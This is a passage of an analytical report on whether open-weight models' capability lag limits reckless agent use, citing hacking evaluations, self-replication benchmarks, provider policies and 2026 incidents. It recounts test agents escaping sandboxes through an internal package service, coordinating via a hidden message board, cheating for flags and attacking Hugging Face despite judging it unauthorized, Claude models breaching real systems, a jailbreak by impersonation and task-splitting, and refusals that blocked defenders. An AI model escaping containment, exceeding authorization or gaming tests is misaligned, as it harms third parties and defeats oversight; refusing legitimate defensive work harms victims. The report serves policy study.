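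Some of her suggested preparations would still help, such as teaching the operators of critical infrastructure about AI-driven attacks, building new defensive software and planning how to recover from large attacks. Better security protects a water company from a runaway agent as well as from a criminal. Her biological measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, are less relevant to somebody carelessly telling an agent to make money.

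### Can stronger models contain weaker ones?

The frontier's lead could remain useful after open models cross the threshold, if defenders use the stronger models. Software security is the most promising case. A closed model might find a flaw months before any open model can exploit it, and the software's maker could fix it in the meantime. Pilz and colleagues think this can work, depending on how far ahead the defender's model is, whether the field favours attack or defence, and what defenders are legally allowed to do.

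Biology may favour the attacker. A very capable model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model helped design. The defender's advantage also shrinks if the dangerous task has a performance ceiling, beyond which more capable models perform no better. Defenders could still run more copies of a model than an individual can afford, but that helps only if more copies can stop the attack.

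Even in software, finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. For the fix to arrive before open agents can exploit the flaw,

time to find + time to fix + time to install ≤ lag

A stronger model shortens the time it takes to find and fix a flaw. Installing the fix depends on other things, such as whether a hospital can take its systems offline and whether anyone still maintains an old router. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw as soon as it is able to, the maker fixes it within two weeks, and most users need another six months to install the update. If open models lag by ten months, those users finish in time. If the lag is three months, agents running on open models can exploit the flaw on unpatched machines for three and a half months. A better defensive model could shorten that period by at most two weeks. Using closed models to find and fix flaws first therefore works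 best for online services that one company can update for everyone at once.

Institutions can be slow in other ways. Pilz and colleagues note that AI companies may not build defences unless governments pay for them, and that a defensive system may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without a person approving each decision. Such a system is itself risky, even if a careful organisation runs it. Protecting people from AI-driven manipulation might mean monitoring their private messages. Toner accepts that frontier models can defend against weaker ones in some cases, but counts this as one part of using the buffer.

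Pilz and colleagues point out that advanced AI will be hard to use for defence if it is hard to control. They add that the gap between leading developers and others could narrow if the leaders put safety ahead of new capabilities, while rising efficiency keeps bringing others closer to building an uncontrollable model. A defender's lead is therefore more likely to protect against criminals with weaker tools than against a general failure to control advanced AI.

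### Models that improve after release

A date of T + lag is right only if an open model gains no capabilities after release, and Llama 3.1 405B is a counterexample. Once the s1 dataset appeared in February 2025, anyone could cheaply turn the model into a reasoning model. Its weights already held most of what this needed, but people had lacked a method for drawing it out.

Open-weight models cross a capability threshold when a new model is released above it or when someone discovers a technique that lifts an old model over it, whichever happens first. Lags measured between releases miss the second case. A technique that took a closed lab a year to develop could be applied to old weights within days of publication, because the weights, which are the expensive part to produce, are already widely available.

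A better harness can have a similar effect without any training. When METR ran the same tasks in two setups, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in one and 6.0 in the other, and o3's was 94 minutes against 78. At a four-month doubling time, the difference for GPT-4o equals about two and a half months of progress. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, and the differences were very small on METR's newer tasks, so this is weak evidence of how large the effect is. METR also didn't try to find the harness that would get the most out of an old model, as a determined hobbyist might.

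The Llama upgrade made little practical difference because DeepSeek-R1, an open model that could already reason, had come out the month before. So far, open models seem to have improved more through new releases than through upgrades to old models. That could change if open releases slowed or stopped, because everyone would then work on improving the best existing weights. Toner says her strategy could fail if someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

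The LessWrong commenter who raised the Llama example proposed judging what has spread by the computing power used in training and by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, rather than by what a model can do at release. Both give some idea of how much a model might do once people learn how to use it, but neither predicts when that will happen. A government relying on the buffer would therefore also have to retest old open models whenever a promising new technique appeared.

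## Can open-weight models already act autonomously in dangerous ways?

The first half of premise 4 is that open-weight models are still below the dangerous-autonomy threshold. Nobody can safely test this directly, because that would mean releasing an agent and seeing whether anyone could stop it. Evaluators instead test abilities that such an agent would probably need: keeping a long plan on track, breaking into computer systems, obtaining money or computing power, and copying itself to other machines.

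A reckless user can supply some of this by giving an agent a funded account and a rented server, which cover its need for money and computing power at least for a while. Whether a model reaches the threshold therefore depends partly on how the user deploys it.

Evaluators have published a lot on how well open-weight models hack, but very little on how well they acquire resources or copy themselves. The hacking tests also tell the model to attack, as a criminal would. A careless user's agent would have to start hacking without being told to, and the tests show only how much harm it could do then, not how likely it is to start.

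### Breaking into networks

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) is the fullest public comparison of open and closed models at hacking. It comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tracked AI models' hacking abilities since 2023. AISI ran two kinds of test on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two open models it thought most likely to lead the field.

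The first kind consists of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need. Of the 70, 18 suit a technical person new to security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years of experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the fragments of text a language model reads and writes). At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it. When AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and raised the limit to 50 million tokens, the open models still matched the same closed ones.

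The second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish without help. "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking. The other ranges gave broadly similar results.

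AISI concludes that the best open models trail by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The ranges overlap slightly, and the newer one is based on only two models, so the lag has probably shortened, but it is hard to say by how much.

The simulated networks have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so every model looks more dangerous than it would be against a well-run company. AISI also used only a few networks, and it cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill to continue or has lost track of a long task. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it has probably underestimated them slightly.

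The four-month figure also may not hold in the future. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would make similar jumps.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached much the same view of GLM-5.2 with different tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model as capable at hacking as Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which is six months older. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so faulty third-party hosting cannot explain the result. It judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

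### Kimi K3 finishes the attack once

As it had promised, AISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 next, working with CAISI before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average. GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, averaged step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

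Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the same attack, the two most reliable in six and seven out of ten attempts.

Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits, programs that use a software flaw to make a computer do something it shouldn't. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores how far they get towards a full takeover. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The leading closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the target machine, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

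These results are preliminary. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the two institutes could run, and its overall hacking score comes from ExploitBench alone. But the difference between 0 and 20 out of 41 is too large to be noise, and it fairly clearly separated what open and closed models could do in July 2026.

### Did GLM-5.3 repeat the April jump?

That line was less clear by the autumn. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company warned the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Two weeks is short compared with a lag of several months, and Z.ai then released the weights.

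Estimates differ on how far GLM-5.3 trails the frontier. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) ranks it as the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, puts the lag at about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. If both estimates count back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matched the frontier of January or February 2026 by Epoch AI's estimate and that of April by the institute's. Only the institute's estimate would then mean that GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with the April jump.

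Two further results reported by The Straits Times suggest that the answer depends on the task. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, against 14% for its own Mythos. Irregular, an AI security research firm, found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar though not identical test. GLM-5.3 therefore seems closer to the closed models in writing exploits than in carrying out long operations. Anthropic's finding would be more convincing with independent confirmation, because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and a 12% success rate means little without knowing how hard the targets were.

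### From a published fix to a working attack

Some of that confirmation comes from a study of Firefox. When a software maker fixes a security flaw, the corrected code is sometimes public before users get the update. An attacker who can work out the flaw from the fix can then attack anyone who doesn't have the update yet.

*AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that had been published but not yet shipped into working one-click exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A one-click exploit requires only a single click from the victim.

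Closed models had done this before. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built eight working exploits by itself. It also managed eight full takeovers from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. The two studies counted successes differently, so they don't show which model is better. Still, an ability that was news in a restricted closed model in 2026 was available in a downloadable one before the end of that year. Anthropic says a shortage of human expertise used to be the main limit on this kind of work.

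This weakens one of the more hopeful uses of the lag. The hope that users could install a fix before open models caught up assumed that open-weight agents could not attack a flaw until they were capable of finding it themselves. A published fix shows them where to look. For flaws that a model can reconstruct from the fix, the exposure is closer to

exposure = time to install − time to build the exploit

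counting both from the day the fix becomes public. The lag doesn't appear in this formula at all. If users take six months to install an update, as in the earlier example, and an open model can build the attack from the fix in a week, they are exposed for nearly all of that time. Faster updates still help, and so does keeping the fix private until the update is ready.

An agent that got out of its user's control could use the ability shown in the Firefox result to break into ordinary people's computers, many of which run out-of-date software. The result is therefore relevant to reckless use, even though a reckless user has no interest in attacking Firefox.

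### Do open models fall further behind on long tasks?

On AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on narrow tasks and by nearly seven on the simulated network. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months and more than seven, respectively. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found the same pattern outside hacking. Open models were about four months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which consists mostly of shorter problems, and up to eight months behind on METR's time horizons.

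AISI offers two possible explanations. Developers who are not in the lead may train harder for the well-known benchmarks, or open models may struggle more than closed ones as tasks get longer. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 fit both:

| Benchmark | What the model does | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answers multiple-choice science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
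| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixes reported bugs in real software | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| CTF-Archive | Solves difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | Builds attacks from known flaws | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench | Rewrites whole tools in another programming language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 nearly matches the closed models on science questions but gets about half their score on PortBench. PortBench is the only private benchmark of the five, though, so its length may not be the reason for the larger gap. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that Z.ai could not have trained on. The science scores are also too close to the top of the scale to show much difference between the models.

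Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports results from short technical tasks, multi-stage attack scenarios, and open-ended searches for flaws in real software. Kimi K3 did well on the short tasks. It was also the first open-weight model to solve one of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. GLM-5.2 had often completed the first steps of these scenarios but never finished one. Kimi K3 made progress in the open-ended searches but had no verified successes. Based on the transcripts, Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with security knowledge than with staying coherent over a long operation, recovering from setbacks and turning partial progress into a result.

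Simple arithmetic shows why a small difference in reliability becomes a large one over a long task. If an attack takes n steps in a row, and an agent gets through each one with probability p, then

chance of finishing = pⁿ

Kimi K3's one success in ten on a 32-step attack corresponds to a 93% success rate per step. The best closed models succeed six or seven times in ten, which corresponds to between 98% and 99% per step. This difference of about six percentage points would hardly show on a test of short tasks, but over 32 steps it makes the closed models six or seven times as likely to finish.

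The formula is crude, because some steps are harder than others and an agent can retry a failed step. It predicts that Kimi K3 would average about 12 steps, but the model averaged 17. Even so, the compounding that creates a large gap on long tasks can also close it quickly, with only modest improvement on short ones. If Kimi's successor got through 96% of steps instead of 93%, it would complete the attack 27% of the time instead of 10%. Results on Irregular's scenarios followed this pattern. At the end of 2025, every model with published results scored zero. The leading closed models began to solve some of the scenarios in early 2026, and Kimi K3 solved one that summer.

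Open-weight models seem to lag further behind on long tasks, since several sets of tests by different people show this, but the size of that lag is uncertain. Time horizons would be the natural measure, but as of August 2026 METR's log had none for GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. AISI's eight-month figure predates all three models, and AISI calls it an upper bound.

### Money, computing power and copies

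An agent that copies itself is much harder to stop than one that runs on a single machine, because switching off one copy leaves the others running. Claims that open-weight models can do this go back to December 2024, when Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that agents built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B had made live, separate copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, respectively. They described this as crossing a red line.

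The result is less alarming than it sounds, because copying a model only requires copying some large files and starting a program, which is routine for any agent that can operate a computer. It is harder to get access to someone else's computer, to pay for it, or to keep the copy running once the owner notices.

AISI tests those harder parts separately with a benchmark called RepliBench. Its tasks cover obtaining computing power and the model's weights, copying the model onto new machines and keeping it there. They include passing the identity checks that banks require and buying computing time from a cloud company. On 11 of the tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new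 machines and keep their access.

The tasks are simplified, and a real agent would have to complete all of them in sequence without anyone noticing. In 2025, AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory, and it had seen no evidence of a model trying to copy itself unprompted.

If open models lag by less than a year on these tasks, as they do on most others, the best of them should have passed 60% by the summer of 2026. This is an inference from other tests, and the lag could well be longer for tasks that require an agent to survive over time.

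Open weights make one of the four stages, obtaining the model's weights, trivial. To copy itself, an open-weight model can download its weights from a public website, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, whereas a closed model would first have to get past its developer's security and steal them.

The best open models are too large for a runaway agent to spread by copying itself onto hijacked laptops. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Irregular. At one byte per parameter, that is 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory, and even the smaller GLM-5.2 ran on data-centre chips when CAISI tested it. The agent would need powerful machines, which are expensive and have owners who check the bills. Smaller open models would fit on many more computers, but they are less capable of breaking into them. An agent could also copy only its harness and pay an inference host to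 run the model, though the host could then cut it off.

Reckless deployment makes it easier for an agent to get money. AISI examined more than 1,000 public connectors that let AI agents use financial tools, and found that between December 2024 and July 2025 new ones increasingly let agents carry out transactions instead of just reading data. An agent that fails every test of obtaining money may still be able to pay for a server without tricking anyone, if its user has connected it to a bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet.

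### On which side of the threshold?

The threshold has two parts, causing serious harm and being hard to stop, and open-weight models are closer to meeting the first. Kimi K3 can sometimes take over a weakly defended network, and GLM-5.3 can write attacks on a widely used browser. If someone used either model against a hospital or town council with poor security, the harm could be serious. There is no comparable evidence that an open-weight agent could keep running once people were trying to shut it down. None of the tests described here included an active defender against an open-weight model, and in 2025 even the best models were weakest at copying themselves and persisting.

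The best open-weight models are probably still not capable enough to survive on their own as agents. That judgement relies heavily on a lack of evidence to the contrary, and the most relevant self-replication tests are more than a year old.

The most capable closed models give some idea of what open-weight models may do next. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a new simulated network that AISI built with professional security and no planted attack path. In December, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6 Astra typically stayed on task for 42.6 hours before it broke in.

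The network still had no security team to respond, some protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre stressed that the result doesn't prove a model could evade a capable security team. But OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so an open-weight model would be able to do the same between January and April 2027 if the lag is four to seven months, or in July if it is the ten months seen on some private benchmarks.

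Real incidents so far are slightly reassuring. A September 2026 Reuters review, cited by The Straits Times, found at least 20 studies of misbehaviour by agents running on Chinese models. It found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operators' control, as agents at American companies had. But the American companies were monitoring their own systems and could report what happened. Nobody does this for the copies of an open-weight model that people run on their own hardware, so an escape could go unreported unless the user admitted to it or a victim traced the attack.

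## Do closed providers restrain reckless use of their own models?

Premise 1 is that closed providers restrain reckless use of their own models. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can set terms of use, train the model to refuse some requests, run classifiers over its output, monitor and ban accounts, check identities, and reserve the most dangerous abilities for approved customers. Companies built most of these measures to stop people who mean harm. For the lag to limit recklessness, at least some of the measures must also stop well-meaning people who delegate too much to a model.

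A good test is the earlier example of a user who gives an agent their email and bank login and tells it to grow the business.

### What the terms of use require

OpenAI comes closest to banning careless delegation. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit customers from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. The rule covers transactions and decisions that seriously affect somebody's rights, safety or "other consequential interests", and the sensitive areas include finance, employment and critical infrastructure. Letting an agent reject job applicants without human review would break the rule. Letting an agent waste its user's own savings on advertising might also break it, depending on whether OpenAI counts the user as the person affected.

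Anthropic's rules are more detailed. Its *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, requires a qualified person to review high-risk recommendations about individuals, such as a diagnosis or a loan refusal, before anyone relies on them. If Claude controls machinery that could injure somebody, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time, and the machine must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. The high-risk rules cover more than they did in 2025, when they applied only to outputs that consumers would see.

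Anthropic has no equivalent rule for software agents, so somebody who connects Claude to a company's servers generally doesn't need a person ready to stop it, as they would with a factory press. Its high-risk requirements also exclude business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual, which would exempt most of what an agent does to grow a business. Anthropic otherwise makes users responsible for ensuring that their agents follow its general policy.

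That general policy mostly addresses deliberate misuse. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) gives examples of what people may not do with agents, and nearly all of them require intent. They include covert tracking, phishing, running fake accounts, installing malware and making fraudulent payments. One exception is overwhelming a server with traffic, which a badly supervised agent could do by accident. The examples include no precautions against accidents.

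Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) doesn't mention agents, but it forbids automated decisions that harm people's rights in high-risk domains if no human supervises them. Google's business customers have separate terms for AI agents, according to Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*.

| General usage policy | Human oversight | Unattended software agents | Spending by agents |
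|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Review of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas | No general rule | Review of high-stakes transactions, but no cap |
| Anthropic | Review of high-risk advice and decisions about individuals, and a person able to stop dangerous machinery | No general rule, but users answer for their agents | No cap |
| Google | Supervision of harmful automated decisions in high-risk domains | No mention of agents | No rule |

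None of the three general policies limits how long an agent may run or how many other agents it may start.

OpenAI once required developers to submit their applications for review and wait for approval, according to the change log in its usage policies. It dropped the wait in October 2022, and two weeks later it stopped requiring developers to register applications at all, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. Whoever connected ChaosGPT to OpenAI's API five months later therefore didn't have to register it first. Advance review is much better suited to preventing carelessness than monitoring, because it lets a provider ask how a customer will supervise an agent before the agent does anything. OpenAI still requires advance review for companies that want to resell direct access to its models.

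### Refusals and classifiers

Refusal training and output classifiers both respond to the content of a task, and they can be strict when that content looks dangerous. In a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the benchmark. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks it was given.

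The safeguards on other closed models are easier to bypass. Universal jailbreaks are prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many kinds of request. The Next Web also reports that FAR.AI, a nonprofit, found hundreds of them for Grok 4.5, made by xAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made by Google. But a company can patch a jailbreak in a model it hosts.

These filters won't flag an instruction to grow a business, but they may help later if the agent starts doing something its user never asked for. An attack on somebody's server looks much the same to a classifier whether a criminal ordered it or an unsupervised agent started it on its own. A closed provider's customer could therefore get some protection without having thought about safety.

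OpenAI and Anthropic claim that their filters would have worked this way in the incidents of 2026, when their own agents broke into other organisations during tests. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that its production guardrails would have detected its agents' attack as unsafe. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) makes a similar claim about the safeguards on its publicly available models. If the companies are right, this is the best evidence for premise 1 as it applies to recklessness. However, both were judging their own products after the fact, and neither claim covers harm that looks like normal work, such as an agent logging in with valid credentials and deleting the wrong customer database.

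### Monitoring, bans and approved customers

Monitoring lets a provider see a pattern across many requests that look innocent individually. The best-known success is Anthropic's disruption of a group that it named GTG-1002 and believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that the group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target about 30 organisations. The attackers got past Claude's refusals by posing as employees of a security firm doing defensive tests and splitting the attack into small tasks. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for about ten days, banned the accounts and notified the organisations affected.

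The bans took away the group's access to a frontier model, as premise 1 requires, but only after the group had broken into a few of its targets. A ban limits how long an attack lasts, but an attacker who has lost a Claude account can move to an open-weight model.

The business owner would probably never come to Anthropic's attention. Anthropic can warn, slow down, suspend or cut off customers it suspects of breaking its policy, but handing too much to an agent mostly doesn't break that policy. Anthropic also can't tell from the requests whether anyone is watching the agent. A provider that charges by use earns more from an agent that runs all week than from one stopped after an hour. Anthropic did stop Claude Code subscribers from using their allowance with outside harnesses such as OpenClaw, but TechDefused's *Anthropic cuts off Claude Code subscribers from third-party AI agents* describes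 this as a billing change, and subscribers could carry on by paying for what they used.

Providers combine identity checks with restricted tiers. Anthropic's verification programmes let customers doing security or life-science work apply for looser filters. OpenAI makes exceptions for particular partners after considering who they are, what they plan to do, what safeguards apply and how they will comply. Asking about safeguards could reveal carelessness, but only among people who want something OpenAI would otherwise forbid, and the business owner has no reason to apply.

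These checks also rest on the assumption that reputable organisations are careful. The best-documented failures of 2026 happened at the providers themselves, which would pass any identity check.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model, about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test called ExploitGym, which required them to exploit software flaws to retrieve a secret string.

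OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to measure what the model could do. It relied on sandboxes, virtual computers meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. But the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, an internal service for installing software packages, and Artifactory could reach the internet.

Agents had found this opening during training, well before the test. On 12 May one left a note in Artifactory asking whether others had a missing file. Agents then turned the service into a message board, and on 26 May one used Artifactory to get online. By 4 July they were using the service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let the hacking tests resume. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the message board and were back on the internet.

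Over the next few days, agents shared login details for Hugging Face that people had accidentally left public, found previously unknown flaws in its systems and ran their own code on dozens of its servers. They were looking for solutions to ExploitGym. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued. On 19 July, a security alert about unusual activity finally prompted OpenAI to investigate.

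Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days before that alert, without knowing who was responsible. The software developer Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

OpenAI was careless in overseeing the agents, though their assigned goal was narrow and nobody at the company told them to attack another one. A team inside OpenAI had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the July outage didn't grasp what the agents had been doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Outsiders can't fully check why this happened because, according to Fortune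 (2026), OpenAI asked the two independent reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July.

The agents' persistence is more relevant to ordinary users than their hacking skill. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some tasks may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Most of the agents had already got their flag by cheating. They kept attacking because they had read online that the test also checked how a model found its flag. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

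A customer could create similar conditions by giving an agent a goal it can't reach, a large budget and no acceptable way to give up. For some businesses, "grow the business" may be an unreachable goal.

### Anthropic finds three breaches of its own

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for cases in which Claude had reached the internet. It found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had assigned Claude the tasks in test environments run by Irregular, the security firm that later tested Kimi K3. Claude kept its safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses for the public. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

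| Model | How it reached a real target | What it did | What it did on seeing signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | The fictional target had the same name as a real company's website | Took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data | Continued in all four runs |
| Mythos 5 | It published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software | The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
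| Unreleased research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach the fictional one | Broke into one company's web application | Stopped |

The newest model behaved best. Anthropic warns against reading much into that, because the three models faced different situations.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. That makes them a better example of recklessness, because the models were mostly doing what Anthropic had asked, acting on false information Anthropic had given them, while nobody watched in real time. Six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, would be a good safety record for a single user, but a company that runs that many tests should expect a few such incidents.

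In these cases the labs themselves did the delegating, and two of the models were so new that no customer had them. The lag argument depends on the boldest delegation happening outside the labs, on weaker models. A lag between closed and open-weight models gives no protection here, because the models that escaped are the most capable ones. Both companies also say they deliberately removed their normal safeguards, and they will have to keep doing something similar if they want to know what a model can do before they sell it.

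This weakens the general reassurance that people draw from premise 1, but it doesn't disprove the premise itself, which concerns customers. In the summer of 2026, the worst publicly known accidents with autonomous agents came from frontier models used by the companies that made them.

### When the closed model refuses to help

A different problem arose in Hugging Face's defence, where safeguards that worked as designed hindered the defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its staff had more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker to analyse and first tried frontier models through commercial APIs. This required sending the models large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' filters, which couldn't tell a victim from an attacker, blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they refused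 much of the work.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. By its account, the work took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the attack records inside the company. At the time, Hugging Face didn't know whether its attacker was using a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The attack was later found to have come mainly from a closed model that its developer was running with reduced safeguards.

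GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier at hacking, but it was more useful for this job. Suppose that a closed model accepts a share q of the tasks a user gives it, and that refusals have nothing to do with how hard a task is. The closed model then gets more done only if

q > open model's success rate ÷ closed model's success rate

On CAISI's hacking puzzles, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% and the closed GPT-5.5 scored 70.5%. GPT-5.5 would therefore have to accept more than about 56% of the tasks to solve more of them than GLM-5.2. A user can also send the open model only the tasks that the closed model refuses, but that is awkward during a break-in.

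Refusals can therefore weaken defenders. The lag could help them by giving them stronger models than attackers can get, but if those models won't analyse an attack, defenders fall back on the same open-weight models that attackers use. Verification programmes could restore the advantage for companies approved in advance. A company that applies during an attack may not be approved in time, since an attack can move quickly, as when Hugging Face's attacker moved through its systems over a weekend.

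Hugging Face advises other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before they need it, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. That seems right, since relaxing a filter that can't tell defenders from attackers would help both. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, is more optimistic about open defences. The Next Web reports his view that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

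Refusals also create political pressure to remove them. After the Hugging Face attack, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. He cited a claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that the claim came from a single developer. But the pressure doesn't depend on that claim, because as open-weight models improve, providers lose more customers by refusing, and each refusal withholds less from the user, who can turn to an open-weight model instead.

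### Whether labs notice and stop

Labs can at least find out what their agents have done, tell the victims and stop, while an anonymous user may do none of these things. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it first saw signs of a problem. It contacted the affected organisations four days later and published its account on 30 July. OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July, two days after its alert. It stopped the ExploitGym runs, quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed some training.

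The providers were much slower to notice. Anthropic's earliest breaches dated from April, but it looked for them only after OpenAI's disclosure in July. OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet without permission 54 days before the alert that led to the full investigation. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, and the attack might have lasted longer if Hugging Face had been less vigilant.

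A self-hosted agent could be harder still to catch. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations that Claude had broken into. Neither had noticed the breach, and they learned of it because Anthropic kept transcripts, searched them and got in touch. A hobbyist might never read the agent's transcripts or know whom to warn. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon have abilities comparable to those of its July agents.

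## Which models do hobbyists and personal agents run on?

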